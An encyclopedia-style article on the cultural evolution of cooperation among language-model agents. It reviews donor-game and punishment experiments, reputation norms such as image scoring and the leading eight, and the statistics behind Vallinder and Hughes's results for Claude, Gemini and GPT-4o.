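# Cultural evolution of cooperation across generations of language-model agents

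## Donor games, reputation and selection

Research on the cultural evolution of cooperation among language-model agents studies how helpful behaviour spreads or dies out when populations of agents go through repeated selection. A language model is a program that continues text. An agent, in these experiments, is a language model that follows written instructions (its prompt) to make decisions in a game. Its base model is the language model it runs on. In the game, an agent can help another by giving up some of its own resources. The experimenters then keep the agents that earned the most and pass their strategies on to newcomers, usually as text. One round of play, selection and replacement is a generation.

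Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether a population learns to cooperate or to free-ride (take help while giving none) when the agents that earn most survive and newcomers copy them. They used populations built from three commercial models. Their concern was deployment, since many agents may soon act for people and companies, who will replace the ones that do badly. They drew on theory from evolutionary biology and game theory.

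### The donor game

Each round of a donor game randomly pairs the players, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give, losing c while the recipient gains a larger benefit b, or refuse, which changes nothing for either player.

In a donor game where giving loses the donor c = 1 and gains the recipient b = 2, suppose each of twelve agents is the donor in six rounds and the recipient in six others. If everyone gives, each agent earns 6 × (2 − 1) = 6. If everyone refuses, each earns nothing. A single refuser among eleven givers earns 12, while the givers average about 4.9. A single giver among refusers ends at −6. Reputation effects aside, an agent earns 6 more by always refusing than by always giving, whatever the others do, although all twelve are better off when all give than when all refuse. Selection by payoff compares agents with one another, so the next generation copies the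 lone refuser because it has the highest payoff.

Repayment between the same two players could change this, but the theory assumes that a pair rarely meets again, and experimenters can arrange the pairings so that it never does. That leaves indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps someone because being seen to help makes third parties more likely to help it later.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that self-interested players who know the number of rounds will refuse to give in every one of them. A donor in the last round refuses because it has no future payoff to protect. A donor in the round before therefore has nothing to protect either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If the game has no final round and every act is publicly recorded, giving can be an equilibrium provided that γ ≥ c/b, where c is the cost of giving, b is the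 benefit of receiving, and γ is the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In their version of the game a donor becomes a recipient in the following round, so the condition requires the weighted future benefit, γb, to be at least as large as the immediate cost, c. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium of the endless game.

Zhu and colleagues class Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 experiment as a finite game in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how many rounds they would play, which weakens this criticism, because backward induction requires a last round that the players can foresee.

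### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled reputation as an image score that starts at 0, rises by one when a player gives and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player has a strategy k and helps any recipient whose score is at least k. In one simulation, 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1 had an average of 2.5 interactions each per generation, then left offspring in proportion to their payoff. After 166 generations every player had k = 0 and so helped anyone whose score was at least 0.

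Image scoring works only if enough donors know the score. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, and suppose that donors who do not know it give the recipient the benefit of the doubt. A refusal saves c today. It forfeits b later if the next donor knows of it, which is an expected loss of qb. Giving can therefore pay only if

qb > c.

Nowak and Sigmund derived two necessary conditions for cooperation based on reputation. The probability q that a donor knows the recipient's score must exceed c/b, which is one half when b = 2 and c = 1. With these values, the average number of rounds per generation must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is about 4.3 at q = 0.8 and 11 at q = 0.6.

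The condition is harder to meet in larger groups. When about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of the population over time in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

The outcome also depends on the starting mix of strategies. Nowak and Sigmund call players who help only recipients with a good score discriminators. A discriminator among refusers loses out because it helps strangers at first and gets little back. In their simplified model, a score records only a player's last act. With b = 2, c = 1, full information and an average of ten rounds, discriminators win in this model only if they start as more than about 61 per cent of the population. Below that share, refusers take over.

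### Unconditional helpers and second-order free-riding

Even an established population of discriminators is vulnerable to players who help everyone, whatever the recipient's score. As long as there are no refusers, these unconditional helpers act exactly as discriminators do and earn the same, so selection does not hold their numbers down and random drift can raise them. Vallinder and Hughes describe them as second-order free riders, because they leave it to others to withhold help from those who never give.

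In the simplified model, refusers can invade again once the share of discriminators falls below c(2 − w)/(bwq), where w is the probability of another round. With the numbers used above, this threshold is again 61 per cent, so the population can contain up to 39 per cent unconditional helpers before refusers can invade. A more valuable gift lowers the threshold, to about 12 per cent when b = 10. In long simulations with occasional random mutation, Nowak and Sigmund saw endless cycles in which discriminators displaced refusers, unconditional helpers drifted in among the discriminators, and refusers came back. Cooperation lasted much longer in simulations without unconditional helpers.

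A further weakness is that the score records a player's refusal but not the reason for it. If agent A means to give but fails by accident, its score drops. B, following the rule, then refuses A, which lowers B's own score. C then refuses B, and C's score drops too. One slip can set off a chain of refusals among players who all intend to cooperate. *A tale of two defectors* (2003) showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once such errors occur. Cooperation was stable under a rule called standing, which also takes account of intent.

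### Justified punishment

The fix is to judge a donor by the recipient's reputation as well as by the donor's act. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa systematically searched norms of this kind, assuming that everyone agrees on whether each player is good or bad. Each norm combines a rule for how to act with a rule for how to assess what others did. They found eight norms, now known as the leading eight, under which a population cooperates almost fully and rare deviants cannot earn more than the rest. The eight share a common core, and *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes them in full.

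| Donor meets recipient | The donor should | After giving, the donor is | After refusing, the donor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good meets good | give | good | bad |
| Good meets bad | refuse | good in four norms, bad in four | good |
| Bad meets good | give | good | bad |
| Bad meets bad | give in two norms, refuse in six | good or bad, depending on the norm | good or bad, depending on the norm |

The eight norms differ on whether a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good (two options) and on how bad players should treat one another (four combinations of act and assessment).

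All eight allow justified punishment, which means a donor can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without losing its own good one. This stops the chain of refusals. After A's slip, B refuses to help A and keeps its good reputation, so C helps B as usual. A recovers its reputation by giving to the next recipient with a good one.

Justified punishment also puts unconditional helpers at a disadvantage, in one of two ways. In four of the norms, helping a bad recipient makes the donor bad, and other players then refuse to help that donor. In the other four, the helper stays good but loses c by helping, while a discriminator refuses and keeps both c and its good reputation. Occasional errors always leave a few players with bad reputations, so unconditional helpers earn strictly less than discriminators and selection works against them, whereas under image scoring it was neutral.

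Murase and Hilbe (2023) confirm in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* that the eight norms are stable whenever b > c, as long as errors are rare and reputations are public. Glynatsi and colleagues extended the analysis to errors of any frequency by calculating the value of a good reputation. Under a norm such as stern judging, which ignores the donor's own earlier reputation, a good reputation has a long-run value of b, and a donor gives up c to keep it when meeting a good recipient. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ, giving raises the chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ instead of by 1, so the condition for stability becomes (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 2 and c = 1, stern judging is stable as long as observers misjudge fewer than a quarter of all acts.

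These results assume an infinitely large population whose members all agree about who is good. Glynatsi and colleagues note that human behaviour largely fits the principles behind the eight norms, but that people do not consistently accept punishment that is justified under those norms. Vallinder and Hughes's experiment with language-model agents departs further from the theory. They gave the agents no reputation labels and no norm, only information about what other agents had done, to test whether a norm would develop.

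### How strategies evolve as text

A norm that would be stable once everyone held it still has to arise and spread. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for this in *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Any mechanism of inheritance that produces the resemblance will do, and he names culture as one possibility. Work on cultural evolution usually lists the conditions as variation, selection and transmission.

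Two language-model agents with the same base model and prompt can write different strategies, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. Experimenters can add more variety by giving agents different prompts or base models.

A new agent reads the strategies of surviving agents in its prompt, then writes its own. This transmission through text is much looser than genetic copying, because the new agent may combine several strategies, drop a clause or add a threshold that no earlier agent used. Loose copying can still satisfy Lewontin's condition, which requires only a resemblance. But if new agents ignored what they read, there would be no inheritance, and payoffs in one generation could not shape the strategies of the next. Rewriting may also introduce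 mutation bias, pushing strategies in one direction regardless of what selection favours.

Selection comes from the experimenter's rule for which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes kept the half of the agents that finished the game with the most resources and replaced the rest. They see the same process outside the laboratory when users abandon an agent that serves them poorly or a company changes an agent's prompt or base model.

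### Update rules and the role of chance

Letting the top half of agents survive is a crude selection rule, and there is no standard formula for how often a strategy would win under it by luck. Other experiments use update rules from evolutionary game theory.

The Moran process keeps a population at a fixed size n. At each step, the process picks an agent with probability proportional to the agent's payoff, copies it, and replaces a randomly chosen agent with the copy. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over the whole population, which is called fixation.

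When all types earn the same payoff, a type that starts with i of the n agents reaches fixation with probability i/n. At every step the type is as likely to gain a member as to lose one, so its expected number of members stays at i. Eventually it has either n members or none. If it reaches fixation with probability P, its expected final number is P × n, which must equal i, so P = i/n.

A single cooperator among twelve agents thus has a 1 in 12 chance, about 8.3 per cent, of taking over by luck alone. If cooperators take over much more often than that across many runs, selection has favoured them. Many runs are needed because even a type whose payoff is always 10 per cent higher than everyone else's takes over from a single member in only about 13 per cent of runs, which an experimenter could not distinguish from chance with ten runs. The benchmark also assumes exact copying, so it does not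 apply if a language model rewrites each strategy as it is passed on.

Payoff-biased imitation needs no deaths. An agent looks at another, compares payoffs and copies the other's setup with a probability that rises with how much more the other earned. The usual choice is the Fermi rule, whose curve has the same shape as a formula in statistical physics:

probability of copying = 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)).

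The payoff gap is the other agent's payoff minus one's own, and β sets how strongly this gap affects copying. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 10 units, the probability of copying the other agent is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the other agent earned 10 units less, the probability is still 0.27, so bad strategies sometimes spread. At β = 0 the probability is always 0.5, and the population changes only by chance. At a very high β, agents almost always copy a higher earner and almost never a lower one. Because β multiplies the payoff gap, its value can only be interpreted relative to the payoffs of the particular game.

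In group selection, groups that do better as a whole contribute more to the next generation. Group selection can favour giving even when refusers earn more than givers within every group, because a group of givers earns more in total than a group of refusers.

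## The donor-game experiment with three model families

Vallinder and Hughes let the donor give any share of its resources instead of a fixed amount, and the recipient received twice what the donor gave. They ran the game with three base models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Agents played in populations of 12, all running on the same base model.

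### One run, step by step

Each agent starts with 10 units. Its system prompt (the instructions it reads first) contains the rules and the goal, which is to hold as many units as possible after the final round. The agent also learns from the prompt that the best-performing half will survive to the next generation. Before play begins, it reasons briefly in writing about what might succeed and then states its strategy in one sentence.

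The game lasts 12 rounds, each with six donors and six recipients, and agents switch roles every round. Before deciding, the donor sees its own strategy, both agents' resources, and a trace, which is a short record of donations by the recipient and by earlier partners. In an example from Vallinder and Hughes, agent 2_4 holds 74 units in round 4 and is paired with agent 1_3, which holds 56. The trace shows that 1_3 gave 60 per cent of its resources to 1_2 in round 3, 1_2 gave 50 per cent to 1_10 in round 2, and 1_10 gave 50 per cent to 1_11 in round 1.

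The trace therefore follows a chain of partners and shows only the most recent of the recipient's own donations. It is empty in round 1 and grows by one donation per round, up to three. Vallinder and Hughes chose this format because it gives the least information that would allow a norm of justified punishment. A donor who sees that 1_3 gave little cannot tell whether this was fair without also seeing how 1_2 had behaved. Informal trials had also suggested that the models could not make use of a full history.

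After play, six newcomers replace the six agents with the fewest resources. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and final scores, and is told to modify these strategies into its own. It therefore knows half of the strategies it is about to face and could write one that exploits them. The new population then plays, and the cycle runs for ten generations in all.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times per model at a temperature of 0.8. Each run involved 66 written strategies and 1,440 donation decisions. A run cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

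Each generation plays the game twice, because a single game would favour the agents that receive in the last round. If all 12 agents give half of their resources every time, the six final recipients end with about 577 units each and the six final donors with about 211. Selecting on that game alone would keep all the final recipients, whatever their strategies. Vallinder and Hughes reset the resources and traces and run a second game, so that every agent is a final recipient once. They rank the agents by their average score over both games.

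### How giving turns into score

The figures of 577 and 211 come from a simple recursion. Suppose everyone always donates the same fraction d. All donors in a round then hold the same amount, a, and all recipients hold the same amount, b, whoever meets whom. A donor keeps (1 − d)a, and a recipient ends the round with b + 2da. Since the roles then switch, the holdings of the next donor and the next recipient follow the rule

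(a, b) → (b + 2da, (1 − d)a).

With d = 0.5, holdings go from (10, 10) to (20, 5) after the first round, (25, 10) after the second and (35, 12.5) after the third. They soon grow by a nearly constant factor λ per round, where λ² = 2dλ + (1 − d), so λ = d + √(d² − d + 1).

| Fraction everyone donates | Long-run growth per round | Average holding after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×1.00 | 10 |
| 0.1 | ×1.05 | 19 |
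| 0.3 | ×1.19 | 78 |
| 0.5 | ×1.37 | 394 |
| 0.7 | ×1.59 | 2,240 |
| 0.8 | ×1.72 | 5,413 |
| 0.9 | ×1.85 | 12,996 |
| 1 | ×2.00 | 30,720 |

Giving ten percentage points more multiplies the final average score by between 1.9 and 2.4, so even a modest difference in generosity has a large effect.

The same compounding distorts averages over several runs. Suppose four populations give 50 per cent and a fifth gives 80 per cent. Their mean score is about 1,400, more than three times what each of the first four earned. A population that gave the mean donation, 56 per cent, would score about 660. Vallinder and Hughes plot average resources over five runs, so one very generous run can raise a model's whole curve. Donations show more accurately how cooperative a population was.

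Free-riders also do well in this version of the game. If eleven agents always give half of what they have, a twelfth that gives nothing ends with roughly twice as much as each of the others and survives into the next generation. Donors can prevent this only by adjusting what they give in response to the trace.

### Results for the three models

On average, only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became more cooperative over the generations. The charts of individual runs in Vallinder and Hughes's shorter conference version (2025) go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. In an interview with Vallinder and Hughes on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, the host, Nathan Labenz, read the final scores as 3,000 to 5,000 for Claude, a couple of hundred for Gemini and practically zero for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's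 average can't be exactly zero in this version of the game, because every agent starts with 10 units and donations never destroy resources, but it is too low to distinguish from zero on Claude's scale.

By the recursion, a score of 5,000 corresponds to a population in which everyone donates about 79 per cent of their resources throughout, even though it is far below the maximum of 30,720. A score of 3,000 corresponds to about 73 per cent, and GPT-4o's scores of at most 40 correspond to about 21 per cent or less.

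Vallinder and Hughes also tracked the average donation in the best run of each model.

| Base model | Change in average donation per generation, best run | Opening donation in a sample strategy, generation 1 | Opening donation in a sample strategy, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | 40% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | "moderate" | "moderate" |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | 20% | 6% |

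Claude's 4.35 per cent increase is almost certainly relative, not in percentage points. Its successful runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent. Nine relative increases of that size would raise these to between 73 and 79 per cent, which matches scores of 3,000 to 5,000. Nine increases of 4.35 percentage points would raise them to about 90 per cent and the score to 12,000 or more, at least twice the top of the published scale.

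Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Two of the five Claude populations failed to develop cooperation. In several Gemini runs, scores rose for some generations and then crashed. GPT-4o's scores declined in all five runs, though the absolute declines were tiny. Vallinder and Hughes call the evolution of cooperation with Claude reliable, which is too strong for three successes in five runs, since that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

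The evidence that Claude gave more than GPT-4o is much stronger than the evidence that their trends differed. In generation 1, before any selection, the five Claude populations gave between 44 and 54 per cent on average, while none of the GPT-4o populations gave much more than 20 per cent, judging by their scores. If the two models were equally generous, there would be a 1 in 252 chance of all five Claude runs ranking above all five GPT-4o runs.

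Initial generosity cannot fully explain the results, because the Gemini agents began almost as generously as the Claude agents, but cooperation among them increased little. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that Claude's strategies may also penalise free-riders more effectively. They leave open whether new Claude agents simply tend to rewrite strategies to be more generous.

### Strategies in the first and tenth generations

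The sample strategies in the table come from randomly chosen agents. The Claude agent from generation 1 gave 40 per cent in the first round and then the average of the donations in the trace, kept between 10 and 70 per cent. If all 12 agents follow this rule, donations stay at 40 per cent for the whole game.

The Claude agent from generation 10 donated 62 per cent in the first round. In later rounds it averaged the donations in the trace, weighting the recipient's own at 76 per cent, that of the recipient's last partner at 19 per cent and the one before that at 5 per cent. It then added 19 per cent and kept the result between 28 and 89 per cent. If the recipient had given less than 24 per cent, it used a harsher formula with a minimum of 25 per cent.

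Because of the added 19 per cent, agents who all follow this rule raise one another's donations to the 89 per cent ceiling within about four rounds. A recipient who gave nothing gets 25 per cent of the donor's resources instead of 89 per cent, so free-riders fall far behind. A population made up entirely of agents who follow this rule would finish well above 6,000 units. The real Claude populations must therefore have included less generous agents, or agents who applied their strategies loosely.

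The strategy also contained a random adjustment of up to two points, a small increase every seven rounds and a bonus for the final 14 per cent of rounds. Agents could never apply the bonus, because they did not know when the game would end. Vallinder and Hughes found that strategies grew more complex over the generations with all three models, most of all with Claude. Greater complexity does not necessarily mean better adaptation, because newcomers can add or copy clauses that, like this bonus, have no effect on payoffs.

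GPT-4o's strategies moved in the opposite direction. The agent from generation 1 opened with 20 per cent, then gave 10 points more to recipients who had donated over half of their resources and 10 points less to the rest, but never less than 10 per cent. The agent from generation 10 opened with 6 per cent. It added 7 points if any donor in the trace had given over 50 per cent, subtracted 4 if any had given under 25, and stayed between 6 and 42 per cent. If everyone followed this rule, no donation could exceed 50 per cent, so the increase would never apply. Donations would remain at 6 per cent, and the average score would be about 14 units. Another GPT-4o strategy from generation 10 opened with 6 per cent and gave nothing when donations in the trace averaged less than 25 per cent. If everyone followed it, all giving would end after the first round.

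The Gemini agents used no numbers in either generation. The sample strategy from generation 10 was to open with a moderate donation, then base later donations mainly on the recipient's last donation and less on that of the recipient's partner. It also included an undefined "forgiveness factor". An agent with such a strategy must decide each time what counts as moderate or generous, and a newcomer who reads it learns little about how much to give. This may be one reason Gemini's early gains did not last.

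### The threshold hypothesis

Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of cooperation at the start to avoid ending in mutual refusal. In generation 1, donations averaged 44 and 47 per cent in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded.

This pattern is weak evidence. There are ten ways to choose which two of five runs fail, so the two that failed would be the two that started lowest one time in ten by chance alone. Vallinder and Hughes also formed the hypothesis from these five runs, so the runs are not an independent test of it.

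Compounding makes it even harder to recognise a threshold from scores. If donations in all five populations had grown by the same 4.35 per cent per generation, the population that started at 44 per cent would have finished near 1,400 units and the one that started at 54 per cent near 5,000, even without a threshold. Support for the threshold hypothesis would require donations to stall or fall in the populations that started low while rising in those that started high.

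The agents' written strategies still make a threshold plausible. Strategies that average the trace preserve whatever level of giving a population starts with. Others contain an explicit cut-off, such as the first-generation GPT-4o rule that rewards donations above 50 per cent and penalises smaller ones. Nowak and Sigmund's model of image scoring also has a threshold, but it applies to the share of players who discriminate rather than the size of their gifts.

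Vallinder and Hughes made ten further Claude runs with the same settings, which could have provided a much better test of whether low initial donations predict failure. If six of the fifteen runs failed and those six had the lowest initial donations, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 5,005. They charted the extra runs' scores but did not report their first-generation donations. A more direct experiment would fix the donations of generation 1 at several levels and compare how the populations develop.

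### Repeated meetings

Vallinder and Hughes incorrectly state that no agent ever faces a partner it has met before, which would rule out direct repayment. With 12 agents and 12 rounds, each agent has only 11 others to meet, so it must meet at least one of them again. Alternating roles reduce the possible partners to six, because six agents donate in the odd rounds, the other six donate in the even rounds, and every pairing joins one agent from each set. Each agent therefore meets each possible partner twice on average. The conference version of their paper does not repeat the claim about partners.

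A schedule can at best ensure that no donor gives to the same recipient twice. Each pair then meets twice, once with each agent as donor, so the second donor could reciprocate.

The design allowed the same two agents to meet repeatedly, but this probably had little effect on the results because agents could hardly have made use of it. The donation prompt contains the donor's strategy, both players' resources and the trace, but does not list what earlier partners gave to the donor. The trace includes a gift from the current recipient to the donor only if the two also met in the previous round.

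### Changes to the game, the trace and the prompt

Vallinder and Hughes repeated the experiment with donations multiplied by 1.5 and by 3 instead of 2. As in the original experiment, cooperation grew with Claude, changed little with Gemini and declined with GPT-4o. Scores are not comparable between these versions because the highest possible average is about 1,080 units with a multiplier of 1.5 and about 3.5 million with a multiplier of 3.

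Vallinder and Hughes also shortened the trace to a single donation, the one made by the recipient. Cooperation then grew less with Claude and no longer emerged with Gemini. The Gemini result adds little, since its populations had made only weak and unstable gains with the full trace. They offer two possible explanations for the Claude result. The longer trace may allow more complex norms that take account of how the recipient's partners had behaved, or it may simply give donors more information about how generous the population is, which they use to adjust their own giving.

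The evolved Claude strategy described above supports the second explanation. Suppose recipient A gave 30 per cent to partner B. An agent with this strategy gives A about 15 percentage points less if B had given nothing than if B had given 80 per cent. An agent that recognised justified punishment would do the opposite, because giving little to a free-rider is more excusable than giving little to a generous partner. Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution that preliminary experiments also supported this explanation, with Claude agents seeming to penalise a recipient equally whether it had withheld help from a free-rider or had simply refused to give.

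In the same interview, Vallinder described several unsystematic trials with other prompts. All the models cooperated when he explicitly told them to. Milder hints, such as a reminder that others might return cooperation, had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o. Its agents gave far more when he assigned them all the same personality, chosen to favour cooperation. But GPT-4o's cooperation didn't grow from one generation to the next in any of these trials.

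Vallinder also tested a mixed population of twelve agents, four on each base model, with two newcomers on each model in later generations. Its scores were only slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time, so four Claude agents were too few to start the growth seen in some all-Claude populations. He suspected that the GPT-4o agents benefited at first from the generosity of the others, who then adjusted their strategies.

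### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of this donor game with models released in 2025 or 2026. A rerun would be technically easy, since Vallinder and Hughes released their code and Hughes said in the interview that testing another model mainly means changing an access key. He especially wanted to see whether models that reason at length before answering could distinguish just from unjust punishment.

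The closest newer study of selection among agents, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma instead of the donor game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning to take the selfish option. Zúñiga Bolívar applied an earlier evolutionary test based on this game to four models from 2025 and 2026: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

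Other evidence suggests that newer models may be less generous at the start. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. The donor game could turn out differently, because a player in a single round has no reason to protect its reputation. The benchmark also compared reputation systems, repeated play, third-party mediators and binding contracts, and found that contracts and mediators were the most effective of these with capable models.

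### Gossip in place of a trace

One extension that Vallinder and Hughes proposed for their experiment was to let recipients write reviews of donors. Zhu and colleagues tested a form of this in 2026 with eight models, but without generations, selection or inheritance. After every decision, the recipient published a message about the donor that all agents could read from then on. The recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote fewer than 150 words.

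Donors in this game can only give a fixed amount or refuse. The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and instructs it to discount each round's payoff by 1 per cent relative to the round before. In one version, the prompt gives the number of rounds. In the other, it states that the rounds will continue indefinitely, although the reported image scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as donor. Zhu and colleagues repeated each condition five times at temperature 0. The table shows the share of decisions in which donors gave in the indefinite version, and the type the researchers assigned to each model.

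| Base model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | reasoning | 0% | 69% |

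Gossip increased giving with every model. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 are imprecise, with standard errors of 22 and 24 percentage points, because individual runs ended very differently.

When the agents knew the number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, which matches the proof that refusal is then the only equilibrium. Some chat models still gave often. Giving also increased, especially among the reasoning models, when the prompt put more weight on future payoffs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, while chat models sometimes cooperate when it does not benefit them. If this also holds in a population under selection, a reasoning model's success would depend heavily on the information in the prompt about the game's length.

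Zhu and colleagues compared public reputation with no reputation at all. In the condition without gossip, they told donors in the prompt that no other agents would observe their action and that nobody would publish a message about it. The comparison therefore does not show that gossip works better than a trace, which every agent in the 2024 experiment had.

Another test, which came closer to isolating the value of words, let recipients publish only a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for these signals. Even when the prompt defined 1 as positive and 0 as negative, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a written message can explain why the recipient approves or disapproves.

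Written messages can also be false, unlike a trace, which the experimenters fill in with exact percentages. Zhu and colleagues therefore added two agents who always refused to give, praised each other and spread false criticism of the other agents. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than these two, because they compared the messages with their own experience and gave less to agents who had repeatedly refused to give.

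The 2024 ranking may not be a lasting feature of each company's models. GPT-4o was the least generous of the three models in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, but the smaller GPT-4o Mini was the most generous of the eight in the gossip study's condition without reputation, where giving could not earn a donor any later reward.

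## Costly punishment and the norms that support it

In the original donor game, a donor could respond to a free-rider only by giving less, which saved the donor resources. Vallinder and Hughes also tested a version with costly punishment. They added two sentences to the prompt, telling donors that they could spend x units to take 2x from the recipient and warning them that others might punish them too. Experiments with human subjects had found that costly punishment can support cooperation.

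### Punishment in the donor game

Punishment reduces the whole population's resources. An agent that spends x units on punishment destroys 3x units in total, which can no longer be donated and doubled in later rounds. If everyone donates half of their resources, a unit that exists after round 3 grows to about 15 units by the end of the game. Spending one unit on punishment in round 3 therefore lowers the population's final total by roughly 45 units.

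The punisher gains little from punishing. It moves x units ahead of the agent it punished but falls x units behind the other ten, so punishing helps it survive only if the two are close rivals for one of the last places among the survivors. If the punished agent gives more afterwards, most of the benefit goes to other agents.

The five runs per model included 7,200 encounters in total. The punishment counts in the table are calculated from the rates Vallinder and Hughes reported.

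| Base model | Encounters with punishment | Approximate number | Average resources compared with the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | 1,029 | much lower |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | 119 | little change |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | 4 | higher |

Vallinder and Hughes concluded that the Gemini agents punished too much. Punishment destroys resources, so the total could have fallen even if these agents were as generous as before. They did not report donations for the version with punishment, or whether the Gemini agents mostly punished free-riders or generous partners.

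The size of Claude's gain is unclear. Vallinder and Hughes call it substantial in their chart's caption but write in the main text that resources increased "somewhat". Its cause is even less clear. There were about four punishments in total, so at least one of the five Claude populations never punished anyone, and at most four of the 50 generations included any punishment. The resources free-riders lost through these punishments can hardly explain a higher average.

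Deterrence could explain why punishment was rare, because nobody has a reason to punish donors who give generously for fear of it. The prompt warned every agent that it could be punished, so newcomers could respond to the threat without having seen a punishment. But the threat was weak, because an agent that thought it through would realise that other agents gain almost nothing by punishing it.

The wording of the prompt might also have raised donations by itself. The extra sentences remind agents that others may react to what they do, and Claude's training data probably included descriptions of experiments in which punishment increased cooperation. If the wording was the cause, the agents would have given just as much even if the punishment option had had no effect.

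Chance is a third possible explanation. Three of the five Claude populations became cooperative in the original game, and Vallinder and Hughes report that more of them improved substantially with punishment, which means four or five. If four of five succeeded with punishment and three of five without it, a split at least this favourable to punishment would occur half of the time even if punishment had no effect. Even if all five succeeded with punishment, the split would occur by chance 22 per cent of the time. A single very generous run could also account for the higher average.

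The published results rule out a direct effect of the punishments themselves, but little else. A control prompt that mentioned punishment but stated that nobody could use it would help separate the effect of deterrence from the effect of the prompt's wording. Comparing donations in generation 1 would also help, because any difference there would have arisen before selection. Both tests would need far more than five runs per condition.

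### Punishing those who do not punish

Costly punishment creates second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled a possible solution, a strategy they called moralist. Moralists cooperate and punish both defectors and those who fail to punish.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Dissanayake, De Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested strategies from this model with agents running on Llama 3.3 70B. The agents played the diner's dilemma, in which a group agrees to split the bill before each member orders a budget or premium meal. Suppose four people eat together, and the premium meal costs 8 more but is worth only 4 more to the person eating it. If only one person orders it, that person pays 2 of the extra 8 and gains 2 overall. If all four order it, each pays the full 8 and loses 4 overall.

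Eight agents met in two groups of four, with one of four strategies written into each agent's prompt.

| Strategy | Behaviour | First starting mix | Second starting mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralist | orders the budget meal, punishes defectors, non-punishers and those who let non-punishers off | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperator-punisher | orders the budget meal and punishes defectors | 2 | 2 |
| Easy-going cooperator | orders the budget meal and never punishes | 1 | 1 |
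| Reluctant cooperator | orders the premium meal until punished, then always the budget meal; never punishes | 2 | 3 |

After ordering, the agents decided whether to punish anyone who had chosen the premium meal. Moralists could then punish agents who had failed to punish. Punishing lowered the punisher's payoff by k and the punished agent's by p. Agents then copied one another's strategies under the Fermi rule. With β = 1, an agent whose payoff is 3 units below another's copies that agent 95 per cent of the time, and one 6 units below copies 99.8 per cent of the time. A single punishment could therefore make an agent abandon its strategy.

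Dissanayake and colleagues ran each combination of starting mix and punishment cost once, for ten iterations. In one version, the language model set the values of p and k. The table shows which strategy prevailed.

| Starting mix | No values given | p = 3, k = 1 | p = 6, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2 reluctant cooperators) | cooperator-punishers | moralists | moralists |
| Second (3 reluctant cooperators) | reluctant cooperators | cooperator-punishers | moralists |

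With explicit costs, strategies that punish replaced the reluctant cooperators in all four runs. This agrees with Boyd and Richerson's model, but four runs are too few to rule out chance. By chance alone, a strategy that starts with two of eight agents would lose 75 per cent of the time, and one that starts with three would lose 62.5 per cent of the time. The reluctant cooperators would therefore lose all four runs by chance 22 per cent of the time.

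The results provide even less evidence about whether moralists do better than cooperator-punishers. Once only these two strategies remained, everyone ordered the budget meal and nobody had a reason to punish, so both earned the same. Chance then determined which one took over, and Dissanayake and colleagues attribute the swings between the two to the random copying process.

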